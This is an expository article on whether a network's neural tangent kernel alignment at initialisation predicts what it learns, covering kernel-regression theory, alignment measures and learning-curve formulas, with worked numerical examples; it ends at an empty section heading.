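# Neural tangent kernel alignment at initialisation as a predictor of what a network can learn

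## Neural tangent kernels and the claim that they predict learning

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a neural network takes two inputs and measures how far a small training step on one moves the network's output at the other. Researchers can compute it from the network's random starting weights, before training, and since 2018 they have used it to predict which tasks a network will learn easily. The kernel breaks functions down into basic patterns and attaches a weight to each. The more closely a task's labels follow the heavily weighted patterns, the fewer examples and training steps the network should need. This match between labels and kernel is usually called alignment.

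Suppose two tasks use the same images, each showing one of two handwritten digits. In the first task, the label records which digit the image shows. In the second, a coin toss decides each label. Anyone can tell before training that the network will learn only the first task, because coin tosses contain nothing to learn. But the network and the images are the same in both tasks, so a theory that explains the difference has to take the labels into account. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier proofs that training succeeds did not distinguish between good and random labels, even though networks take noticeably longer to fit the random ones. A useful theory should account for that difference, and should also handle less obvious pairs of tasks, such as two smooth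 functions of the same inputs.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

In supervised regression there is an unknown target function f, and the learner gets n examples, each an input xⱼ with a label yⱼ = f(xⱼ), sometimes with noise added. The aim is to predict f at new inputs, and the average squared miss there is the test error. Training changes the function that a network computes, so write fₜ for the network's function at training time t and f₀ for its function at the random start. (Plain f always means the target.) The squared loss on the training examples is

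L = ½ Σⱼ (fₜ(xⱼ) − yⱼ)².

Gradient descent lowers L by repeatedly moving the weights θ a small step against the gradient of L. With very small steps, the path of the weights becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L.

A network is a complicated function of its weights. Close to the starting weights θ₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with something much simpler:

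fₜ(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θₜ − θ₀),

where ∇f₀(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can still be a very curved function of x. Training it is just linear regression with one feature per weight. Linear regression uses its features only through their inner products, and the inner product here is the NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced:

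K(x, x′) = ∇fₜ(x) · ∇fₜ(x′).

Its value at the starting weights is the initial kernel, K₀.

The kernel turns up as soon as one asks how the predictions move. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate ∇fₜ(x) · dθ/dt, and for the squared loss dθ/dt equals −Σⱼ (fₜ(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇fₜ(xⱼ). Multiplying out gives

dfₜ(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (fₜ(xⱼ) − yⱼ).

Each training example pushes on the output at x in proportion to its own current error and to its kernel value with x. Now stack the n training predictions into a vector, the labels into a vector y, and the kernel values into an n × n matrix K. The training predictions then obey

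dfₜ/dt = −K(fₜ − y).

This equation is exact for a network of any width under gradient flow, provided K is the kernel at time t. Freezing K at K₀ is an approximation, but it makes the equation exactly solvable.

### Why a network fits some labels faster than others

*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) explains its results using two training inputs. After rescaling, the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and some number c off it, and c is close to 1 when the inputs are similar. If c = 0.9 and both labels are 1, training on each example also reduces the error on the other, and the error shrinks as exp(−1.9t). If the labels are 1 and −1, training on each example cancels most of the progress on the other, and the error shrinks as exp(−0.1t). With the same inputs and network, and starting from an output of zero, reducing the error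 to 1% of its initial value takes about 2.4 units of time for the equal labels and about 46 for the opposite ones, which is 19 times as long.

The general case works the same way. A symmetric n × n matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that the matrix only stretches, and the stretch factor λᵢ is the eigenvalue. In the example the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. Split the error fₜ − y into its components along the eigenvectors, and with K fixed each component evolves on its own:

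(component i at time t) = (component i at time 0) × exp(−λᵢt).

Gradient descent with a finite step size η instead multiplies the component by 1 − ηλᵢ at every step. Arora and colleagues proved that the training error of a real two-layer network closely follows this rule if the network is wide enough and its initial output and step size are small.

In their 2019 experiments, they also found that the true labels on two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs) had large components along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Labels built from the bottom eigenvector were the slowest to fit. Marreddy and Liu later measured this pattern for five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The squared component of the labels along an eigenvector falls roughly as the square of its eigenvalue, over most of the spectrum apart from the top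 few directions. A direction with a tenth of the eigenvalue therefore has about a hundredth of the squared component. They attribute this to the tendency of similar inputs to have similar labels. In the two-input example, labels that barely differ have almost no component along (1, −1), which is the slow direction.

### What happens at infinite width

All of this needs the kernel to stay where it started. For an ordinary network it does not: K₀ depends on the random draw of the weights, and it moves as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues showed that both problems disappear for very wide networks under a particular scaling, in which the weights start as independent standard normal draws and each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. They proved two things about fully connected networks as the hidden layers grow without limit:

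- At the start, the kernel converges to a deterministic function. It depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, but no longer on the particular draw.
- Over any fixed stretch of training on squared loss, the kernel stays at that limit.

The kernel hardly changes during training because a wide network has so many weights that each needs to move only a tiny amount to change the output by a normal amount, so the sensitivities ∇f(x) hardly change either. The proof that the kernel stays constant assumes a smoother activation function than ReLU, max(0, z), but Jacot and colleagues suspect that this assumption is unnecessary, and their experiments use ReLU. The result also depends on how the network is scaled, and under other scalings the kernel can change even in a wide network.

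Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, bounded the gap between a network and its linear approximation in terms of the network's width m. If the limiting kernel's smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is positive and the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, then both this gap and the change in the kernel are at most of order 1/√m throughout training. In their experiments the kernel's change was closer to 1/m, which suggests that the bound on it is loose. They also trained a wide residual network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its outputs tracked those of its linear approximation well. The match gets worse as the training set grows, but extra width makes up for it.

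Jacot and colleagues tested the exponential law on 512 MNIST digits. They computed the second eigenvector of the kernel, then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to produce their starting output plus a multiple of that eigenvector. In theory the output should move in a straight line towards the target, with the error shrinking as exp(−λ₂t). The wider the network, the more closely it followed this prediction. The narrow networks converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernel grew during training.

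If the kernel is fixed and training runs to the end, the network's output at a new input x is

f∞(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀],

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the n training inputs, and f₀ without an argument is the vector of starting outputs on those inputs. The term containing y is a standard statistical method, kernel regression. More exactly, it is kernel ridge regression, which fits the labels while penalising complicated functions, in the limit where the penalty δ goes to zero.

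The bracket is what remains of the starting output f₀. It vanishes on the training inputs and is random with mean zero elsewhere, so a single trained network equals kernel regression plus some noise from its starting weights. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each, and both the average and the spread of their outputs followed the theory. Averaging over many random initialisations removes the bracket, and so does starting with an output near zero, as Arora and colleagues do. f₀ also affects training, because the initial error is f₀ − y rather than −y. Much of the theory takes f₀ to be zero, as does the example below.

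### Eigenfunctions, with a circle as the example

Eigenvectors are defined only on a particular set of training inputs, so describing what happens on new inputs requires eigenfunctions, which are defined over the whole data distribution. A function φᵢ is an eigenfunction of the initial kernel K₀ if averaging K₀(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over random x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x). Each eigenfunction is scaled so that its average square is 1, and any two different eigenfunctions have an average product of zero. The kernel is then the sum of λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over all i. The target is f = Σ vᵢφᵢ, where vᵢ² is its power in mode i. With many training examples, the eigenvectors of the matrix K are approximately the eigenfunctions evaluated at the training inputs, and its eigenvalues are approximately nλᵢ. The numbers below assume that the loss is averaged over the examples rather than summed, which removes the factor n.

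For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's kernel are sines and cosines, because the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) worked out the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with no bias terms (constants added before each activation) and only its first layer trained. In the normalisation used here, a wave that goes up and down once around the circle has eigenvalue 1/8, and one that does so four times has 17/(225π²), or about 0.0077.

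The target f(θ) = √2 cos θ + √2 cos 4θ, where θ is now the angle on the circle, has one unit of power in each of these two waves. If there are many training points, so that training and test error agree, the error evolves as follows.

| Training time t | Frequency 1, share still unlearned | Frequency 4, share still unlearned | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 29% | 93% | 0.94 |
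| 37 | 1% | 75% | 0.57 |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 47% | 0.22 |
| 602 | 0% | 1% | 0.0001 |

By t = 37 the network has learned the slow wave, but most of the fast one is still unlearned. This is spectral bias, the tendency to learn eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first. It also answers the opening question for two targets that mix these frequencies. One has 90% of its power at frequency 1 and 10% at frequency 4, and the other has the reverse. At t = 37 about 6% of the squared error remains on the first target and about 51% on the second.

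Real networks behave much like this. Basri and colleagues measured how long networks took to fit waves of different frequencies k to within 5%. The time grew roughly as k², with fitted exponents between 1.94 and 2.15, for the shallow networks that the theory covers and also for a network with five hidden layers and a residual network with ten. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that the kernel's eigenvalues on the circle fall as 1/k² at any depth, provided the network has bias terms.

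How easily the network learns a frequency depends on that frequency's eigenvalue, and lower frequencies do not always have larger eigenvalues. Without bias terms, the two-layer network's eigenvalue is exactly zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Basri and colleagues trained such a network on 51 points from cos 3θ. It fit all of them but was badly wrong in between, because it can only build functions out of the other frequencies. It had no such trouble with cos 4θ, even though that frequency is higher. Adding bias terms gives the odd frequencies eigenvalues comparable to those of the even ones.

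### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that initial alignment predicts learning can mean two rather different things.

The strong form of the claim is that alignment determines the test error. "Alignment" here must mean the full list of coefficients vᵢ and the eigenvalues, since a single summary score discards too much information. For kernel regression the claim is essentially right. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the expected test error that depends only on those two lists, the number of examples, the ridge and the noise level. The infinite-width theorems extend this result to very wide networks under the right scaling. For a network of ordinary width, the strong form assumes that the kernel does not change enough during training to matter.

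The weak form of the claim is that a network will do worse on the less aligned of two tasks, without predicting the size of the error. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard tested this in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10 images with the sign of one eigenfunction of the initial kernel at a time. For eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, accuracy on held-out images was lower for both ordinary networks and their linear approximations, and the networks took longer to train. The linear approximations did much better than the networks on these tasks. On a different family of tasks, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes, convolutional networks again did better on the more aligned tasks, but they beat their linear approximations. Alignment therefore ranked tasks by difficulty in both families,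 although the linear approximations did not predict the networks' error levels. These were classification tasks, so they test the regression theory above somewhat indirectly.

More recent work weakens the case for the strong form in ordinary networks. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained a standard two-layer network on sparse parities, where the label is the product of a few ±1 inputs hidden among many. Its test error was four to six orders of magnitude below that of regression with the NTK. On smooth targets, the kernel did at least as well as the network. The parity result refutes the strong form for parities but does not by itself refute the weak form, because a network can outperform its kernel on every task while the same tasks remain hard for both.

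The gap is possible because the kernel can also change during training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe it evolving towards the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn a poorly aligned task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, treat the initial kernel's alignment as a measure of how much of this change a task requires before the network does well on it.

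## How alignment between kernel and target is measured

Several measures combine the eigenvalues λᵢ and the coefficients vᵢ into a single number. They weight the spectrum differently, and two of the most common can rank the same pair of targets in opposite orders.

### The alignment A(f) and the start of training

The simplest score is an average over independent pairs of inputs:

A(f) = average of f(x) K₀(x, x′) f(x′) = Σ λᵢvᵢ².

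Alignment is large when pairs of inputs with a high kernel value tend to have labels of the same sign. It weights the target's power in each mode by that mode's eigenvalue, so the modes with the largest eigenvalues dominate the score. Power in a mode with eigenvalue 0.001 adds almost nothing.

A(f) has an exact meaning for training. Suppose the network's output starts at zero and the loss is half the mean squared error over the data distribution. With the kernel fixed, the error in mode i shrinks as exp(−λᵢt), so

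L(t) = ½ Σ vᵢ² exp(−2λᵢt),

and its slope at t = 0 is −Σ λᵢvᵢ² = −A(f). The alignment is the rate at which the loss begins to fall. This holds at any width, because at t = 0 the kernel has not yet had time to change.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give a second expression that leads to the same conclusion. Since K₀ is an inner product of gradients,

A(f) = ‖average of f(x)∇f₀(x)‖².

When the output is zero, the vector inside is the negative gradient of the loss, and gradient flow lowers a loss at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) similarly links kernel–label alignment to how fast classifiers with cross-entropy loss learn.

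Kumar and colleagues make the starting output exactly zero by subtracting it from the network's output throughout training.

### Normalising the score

Doubling the labels quadruples A(f), and multiplying the network's output by a scale s multiplies the kernel, and so A(f), by s². In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, divided out both scales. For a label vector y and kernel matrix K on n inputs, their score is

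yᵀKy / (‖K‖_F ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between K and the matrix yyᵀ, if one reads each matrix as a long list of numbers. For labels of ±1, yyᵀ has a 1 for every pair in the same class and a −1 for every other pair, which Cristianini and colleagues regard as the ideal kernel for the task. The score lies between 0 and 1.

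For targets of equal power on one kernel, ‖K‖_F is constant, so the normalised score ranks them exactly as A(f) does. Comparing kernels is harder because the maximum score, λ₁/√(Σλᵢ²), depends on the spectrum. The top eigenfunction achieves this maximum, which is close to 1 only if one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest. On a kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues, no target can score above 0.1, yet kernel regression learns all the eigenfunctions with enough examples. A higher score may therefore reflect a more concentrated spectrum as well as a better match with the labels.

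Low scores are also normal in high dimensions. Takakura and Suzuki (2024), in *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective*, studied targets that depend on a single direction of a d-dimensional Gaussian input and proved that the alignment at initialisation is at most of order 1/√d. They used the kernel defined by the first layer's outputs, not the NTK, but measured alignment with the same score.

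### Centring, and what the labels' mean does

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, argued that the normalised score has a serious flaw, which they removed by centring. Centring subtracts the average feature vector from every input's features before computing the kernel. In matrix form, K becomes CKC, where C = I − 11ᵀ/n and 1 is a vector of ones. They centre yyᵀ in the same way, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the labels.

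Their example has just two possible inputs, (−1, 0) with label −1 and (1, 0) with label +1, and the kernel x·x′ + 1. The task is trivial whatever the class proportions, but the uncentred score depends on them. If a fraction p of the data sits at the first point, the uncentred score is √(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 0.71 for balanced classes and 0.91 for a 90:10 split, while the centred score is 1 for every split.

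They also measured how well each score correlated with the accuracy of different kernels on five small datasets. On a DNA classification task called splice, the correlation was 0.95 for the centred score and −0.45 for the uncentred one. On a robot-arm regression task, the correlations were 0.96 for the centred score and 0.86 for the uncentred one, and on the other three datasets they differed by less than 0.02. Each test compared many kernels on one set of labels, whereas the claim about initial alignment is mostly about many targets on one kernel.

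The target's mean also affects A(f). For the two-layer ReLU kernel on the circle, the constant function is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1/π², or about 0.10. Adding 1 to the target √2 cos 4θ raises its A(f) per unit of power from 0.0077 to 0.054, a factor of seven, although the cosine is as hard to learn as before. The higher score correctly reflects that a network starting from zero has to learn the mean and learns it fast, but it gives little information about the rest of the target. Subtracting the mean from the labels before both training and scoring avoids this problem.

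NTK papers differ in whether their alignment formula centres the kernel, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) writes out the centring matrix and applies it. Kumar and colleagues use the name "centered-kernel alignment" but print the uncentred formula. The difference could matter in their main experiment, because their target, half the square of a projection of the input, is never negative and so has a nonzero mean.

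Cortes and colleagues also proved an error bound for regression. If the labels have mean square 1 and the centred score is ρ, a kernel-weighted average of the labels predicts with mean squared error at most 2(1 − ρ). Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, so the bound is informative only when ρ is above ½, and any kernel that spreads its weight over many modes scores lower than that.

### The kernel norm and a bound on test error

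A different score divides by the eigenvalues instead of multiplying by them. The squared kernel norm of the target is

‖f‖²_K = Σ vᵢ²/λᵢ,

and its sample version is yᵀK⁻¹y. Small is good here. Power in a mode with a tiny eigenvalue, which A(f) ignores, can make the kernel norm enormous.

The sample version of the kernel norm, yᵀK⁻¹y, is the squared distance between the initial and final weights when gradient descent trains the linear approximation from zero output. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the gradients ∇f₀(xⱼ), so that ZᵀZ = K. Arora and colleagues summed the steps of gradient descent and found a total weight change of ZK⁻¹y, whose squared length is yᵀK⁻¹ZᵀZK⁻¹y = yᵀK⁻¹y. A(f), by contrast, is the squared gradient at the start of training.

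From this distance they derived a bound on test error. With high probability, the expected loss on new inputs is at most

√(2yᵀK⁻¹y / n),

plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The argument has two main steps. First, a wide enough real network moves about as far as its linear approximation does. Second, the set of networks within that distance of the start is too limited to fit random signs well, and a standard theorem then says that low training error carries over to new data.

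The theorem's conditions are fairly strict. The network has two layers and only the first is trained, inputs have length 1, labels lie between −1 and 1, the starting weights are small, and the width is a high-degree polynomial in n and in the inverse of K's smallest eigenvalue. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction, so the theorem covers a capped absolute error but not the plain squared error. The width does not appear in the main term of the bound.

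The bound separates real labels from random ones. For inputs of length 1, this kernel has ½ everywhere on its diagonal, so its n eigenvalues average ½ and their reciprocals average at least 2. If each label is set to ±1 by a coin toss, yᵀK⁻¹y is therefore at least 2n on average, which makes the bound about 2 or more. Such a bound is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1, which is the right result because random labels contain nothing to learn. In 2019 experiments on pairs of MNIST and CIFAR classes, Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the true labels with random ones, and the bound's main term rose roughly in step with the test error.

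The bound is weak when labels are noisy. Independent label noise of variance σ² adds at least 2nσ² to yᵀK⁻¹y on average, so the bound stays near 2σ or above however many examples there are.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites the bound as a sum over eigenvectors and concludes that good generalisation requires the labels to have small components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The bound shows only that a good guarantee requires this, because a network can generalise well even when an upper bound on its error is large.

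### Why high alignment does not guarantee a small norm

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues connect the two scores with a short lemma. Write ‖f‖² = Σ vᵢ² for the target's total power, and split each term into two factors:

Σ vᵢ² = Σ (√λᵢ vᵢ)(vᵢ/√λᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the root sums of squares, so

‖f‖² ≤ √(Σ λᵢvᵢ²) × √(Σ vᵢ²/λᵢ) = √A(f) × ‖f‖_K.

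Squaring and rearranging gives

‖f‖²_K ≥ ‖f‖⁴ / A(f).

The kernel norm must therefore be large when alignment is low. When alignment is high, the lower limit on the norm is small, but the norm can still be far above it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call high alignment a good proxy for a small norm, which may be true of many tasks, but the lemma does not prove it.

The proxy can fail badly, as the following example shows. Suppose a kernel has 100 eigenfunctions at each of the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Targets P and Q both have total power 1. P has half its power in the eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and half in those with eigenvalue 0.01, while Q has all its power in those with eigenvalue 0.1.

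| Score | P | Q | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment A(f) | 0.505 | 0.1 | P |
| Normalised alignment | 0.050 | 0.010 | P |
| Lower limit on the squared norm, 1/A(f) | 1.98 | 10 | P |
| Actual squared norm | 50.5 | 10 | Q |

The lemma is exact for Q, as it is whenever all the power is at a single eigenvalue. For P, the true squared norm is 25.5 times the limit.

Both rankings are valid. At time t the share of squared error left is ½exp(−2t) + ½exp(−0.02t) for P and exp(−0.2t) for Q. P's error starts falling five times as fast as Q's and stays lower until t is just under 4. But Q's error falls to 1% of its initial value at about t = 23, while P's takes until about t = 196. Similarly, which target has the lower test error depends on the number of training examples.

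Kantorovich's inequality also limits how far apart the scores can be, by capping ‖f‖²_K × A(f) at ‖f‖⁴(λ_max + λ_min)²/(4λ_max λ_min). In the example the cap is 25.5, so P is the worst case for its kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernels Motivate Graph Neural Networks with Cross-Covariance Graphs* (2023) uses a similar relation to argue that if λ_max/λ_min is about the same for all the predictors under comparison, the one with the larger alignment is likely to have the smaller error. But P and Q have the same ratio, because they share a kernel, and the order still reverses. The ratio would also have to be small. It usually is not for a network's kernel over a continuous range of inputs, because the eigenvalues approach zero and there is no finite cap.

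### Cumulative power

One way out is to keep a curve instead of a number. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, use the cumulative power C(ρ), where ρ now counts modes:

C(ρ) = (v₁² + … + v_ρ²) / Σ vᵢ².

A target's cumulative power curve gives the share of its power in the first ρ modes, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. For two targets with the same kernel, the same inputs and noise-free labels, if one target's curve is at least as high as the other's at every ρ, its predicted test error as a fraction of its power is no higher at any number of training examples. This is because that fraction is an average of the errors in the separate modes, weighted by each mode's share of the power, and modes with larger eigenvalues have smaller errors.

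The same reasoning applies to A(f) and the squared norm, which, per unit of power, are averages of λᵢ and 1/λᵢ respectively. So when one target's curve is never below the other's, both scores rank the targets in the same order as the curves. The rankings can differ only if the curves cross, as they do for P and Q. C(100) is 50% for P and 0% for Q, while C(200) is 50% for P and 100% for Q.

Canatar and colleagues plotted the curves for two MNIST tasks using a two-layer network's NTK. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but C(ρ) rose faster for telling 0s from 1s than for telling 8s from 9s, and kernel regression needed fewer examples for the 0s and 1s. The comparison is only heuristic because the tasks have different inputs. The labels were one-hot (1 for the correct class and 0 for the other), so with balanced classes half their power comes from their mean.

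### Estimating the scores in practice

With n labelled examples, yᵀKy/n² estimates A(f), but it is too high on average because the sum includes the diagonal terms K(xⱼ, xⱼ)yⱼ², which pair each input with itself and are positive for any labels. Cristianini and colleagues noted this bias and judged it insignificant, but it can be large relative to A(f) when the target is poorly aligned. In the three-group example, the average diagonal entry is the sum of the eigenvalues, 111. With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, the diagonal adds about 0.11, which doubles the estimate for Q. The estimate for coin-toss labels, whose true alignment is zero, would be about equal to Q's true alignment. Leaving out the diagonal and dividing by n(n − 1) removes the bias.

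Cortes and colleagues proved that the sampling error of the centred score on n examples is at most of order 1/√n, but the constants are so large that, even in the most favourable case, their formula gives a 95% margin of about ±1 at n = 50,000, for a score that lies between 0 and 1. Repeating the calculation on several random subsets gives a more useful estimate of the error.

The kernel norm is harder to estimate than A(f) because it depends most on the smallest eigenvalues, which a finite sample estimates least accurately. C(ρ) is easier to estimate at small ρ, because it then depends only on the top eigenvectors of K. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues computed a closely related quantity for 12,000 images from a two-class version of CIFAR-10. They divided the length of the label vector's projection onto the top 50 eigenvectors by the label vector's full length, which gives the square root of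 C(50). At initialisation, this was 26.0% for a fully connected network, 25.8% for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 22.7% for the much larger ResNet18. The top 50 eigenvectors therefore captured only 5–7% of the labels' power. ResNet18 had the lowest score but reached the highest test accuracy after training, so it is risky to compare architectures by these scores.

At finite width, every score also depends on the random starting weights. In the two-layer network of Arora and colleagues, the kernel value of two inputs is their inner product times the fraction of hidden units active on both. For two unit-length inputs 60 degrees apart, that fraction is one third on average. It varies across seeds by about 14% of its value with 100 hidden units and 1.4% with 10,000. A(f) for this network is also an average of m independent terms, one per hidden unit, so its spread across seeds falls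 as 1/√m. Averaging over several initialisations therefore makes sense for narrow networks.

The size of the kernel matrix grows as the square of the number of examples. Computing it for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues up to 32 hours on four GPUs for a ResNet18 with a single output. LeNet took 20 minutes and the fully connected network took 3 minutes. A(f) can be computed without the matrix, because the gradient formula requires only one label-weighted average of ∇f₀(x) over the data, which takes about as much computation as a single pass of training. Squaring the length of that average reintroduces the diagonal bias, but taking the inner product of two averages from separate halves of the data avoids it.

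## From eigenvalues to test error in kernel regression

Alignment and the kernel norm rank the targets P and Q in opposite orders, and neither score depends on the number of training examples, although test error does. For kernel ridge regression, a formula gives the expected test error from the eigenvalues λᵢ, the coefficients vᵢ, the number of examples n, the ridge δ and the variance σ² of the label noise. With δ = 0, the formula also applies to very wide networks trained to convergence with a kernel that stays fixed.

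Kernel ridge regression predicts

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix and k(x), K and y are as before.

### The formula

Start with the effective regularisation κ, the positive number that solves

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

Each eigenfunction then has a learnability,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

and the expected test error is

E = E₀ (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²), with E₀ = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).

E is the mean squared error on new labels that carry the same noise, so even a perfect prediction scores σ².

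κ acts as a soft threshold on the eigenvalues. An eigenfunction with λᵢ = κ has learnability ½, one with ten times that eigenvalue has 0.91, and one with a tenth of it has 0.09. More examples lower κ, and a larger ridge raises it.

Small eigenvalues also raise κ. A mode whose eigenvalue is far below κ adds about λᵢ/κ to the sum, the same form as the ridge term δ/κ, so together these modes act like an extra ridge equal to the sum of their eigenvalues. This helps explain how kernel regression with δ = 0 can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict reasonably well.

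The factor E₀ comes from the variation between training sets. Averaged over training sets, the prediction contains eigenfunction i with coefficient Lᵢvᵢ, so it misses (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² of the power on average. The coefficient also fluctuates around that average, with variance Lᵢ²E/n. The test error E appears in this variance because anything the regression cannot capture looks like noise at the training points, and the learned modes absorb some of it. Adding the pieces gives

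E = Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² + E Σ Lᵢ²/n,

and solving for E gives the formula. E₀ is also the error that results from training on pure noise of variance 1. It is always above 1, so fitting noise is always worse than ignoring it.

### From Gaussian processes to wide networks

The formula goes back to Sollich's 2001 paper *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, which studied a Bayesian relative of kernel regression. A Gaussian process model treats the unknown function as a random draw whose covariance is the kernel. Its mean prediction equals that of kernel ridge regression with the ridge set to the assumed noise variance. Earlier learning-curve results required the model to match the process that generated the data. Sollich let the two differ in eigenvalues and noise level, but not in eigenfunctions.

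The derivation adds one training example at a time. The error depends on a matrix, and each new example changes that matrix by a ratio of two random quantities. The main approximation is to average the numerator and denominator separately. Treating the number of examples n as continuous then gives a differential equation, and its solution contains the equation for κ.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, applied this method to regression with the NTK. They allowed a fixed target function and split the error into one term per eigenfunction. They also derived the same result with the replica method, a non-rigorous averaging technique from statistical physics. Canatar and colleagues then extended the result to noisy labels and to targets that the kernel cannot fully express, and Simon and colleagues gave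 a much shorter derivation in the notation used above. The κ in Canatar and colleagues is n times the κ here.

### What is exact

Simon and colleagues based their derivation on an exact conservation law. When any function g with average square 1 is the noise-free target, its learnability is the average, over the inputs, of the product of g and the resulting prediction. For an eigenfunction, learnability lies between 0 and 1. The learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly n when δ = 0, and to less than n when δ is positive. This law holds for every individual training set whose kernel matrix is invertible.

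The proof uses a matrix T, fixed by the kernel and the training inputs, that maps the target's coefficients to the predicted coefficients when there is no noise. The learnability of eigenfunction i is the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ, so the learnabilities sum to the trace of T. The trace is the same in every orthonormal basis, and here it equals the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹. At δ = 0 this is the trace of the n × n identity matrix, which is n.

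No kernel is good at everything, because learnability has a fixed total of n for n examples, and a kernel with higher learnability for some functions must have lower learnability for others. The equation for κ expresses the same total, with δ/κ as the part lost to the ridge. Simon and colleagues also proved that raising one eigenvalue never lowers the learnability of its own eigenfunction and never raises that of any other.

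The law also gives lower bounds on test error. For a target with power 1 and learnability L, the expected error is at least (1 − L)². Suppose a symmetry of the inputs and the kernel makes M eigenfunctions equally learnable. With n training examples, each has learnability at most n/M, so its expected error is at least (1 − n/M)² when n is below M. With 10,000 such functions and 1,000 examples, the expected error on any one of them is at least 81% of its power. This argument uses no approximation and doesn't require knowing the eigenvalues.

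### What rests on treating features as Gaussian

The values of the Lᵢ and the formula for E do need an approximation. For δ = 0 and no noise, the derivation by Simon and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Replace the values φᵢ(xⱼ) of the eigenfunctions at the training inputs with independent standard normal draws.
2. Flipping the sign of all the draws for one eigenfunction does not change their distribution. The off-diagonal entries of T must therefore average zero, so on average power in one mode does not leak into another.
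3. Separate mode i from the rest. A standard matrix identity then gives Tᵢᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), where κᵢ depends on the draws and on the other eigenvalues.
4. With many modes, adding or removing one should hardly matter. The κᵢ should then be nearly the same for every mode and every training set, and a single κ can replace them.
5. The conservation law requires the learnabilities to sum to n, which determines κ.
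6. Differentiating the average of T with respect to the eigenvalues gives its variance, and from that E₀.

The derivation reintroduces the ridge and the noise at the end. A ridge is equivalent to a tiny, equal increase in a very large number of eigenvalues, and noise is equivalent to target power in a mode with eigenvalue zero.

The first step is false if taken literally. On the circle, for example, cos θ determines cos 2θ, so the two cannot be independent. The hope is that the error depends only on the means and covariances of the features, as many properties of large random matrices do. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for certain high-dimensional inputs, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no satisfying general explanation. They also cite exceptions, including contrived examples and some noisy problems with low-dimensional inputs.

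Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, made the same Gaussian assumption but proved bounds on the remaining error. Their bound for the expected test error is sure to be small only when n is large and δ is far above √n Σλᵢ. In the three-group example with n = 200, √n Σλᵢ is about 1,570, and a ridge of that size would limit even the top group's learnability to about 0.11. The bounds become infinite at δ = 0, the case that matters for fully trained wide networks, so support for the formula there comes from the less rigorous derivations and from experiments.

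### P and Q at different numbers of examples

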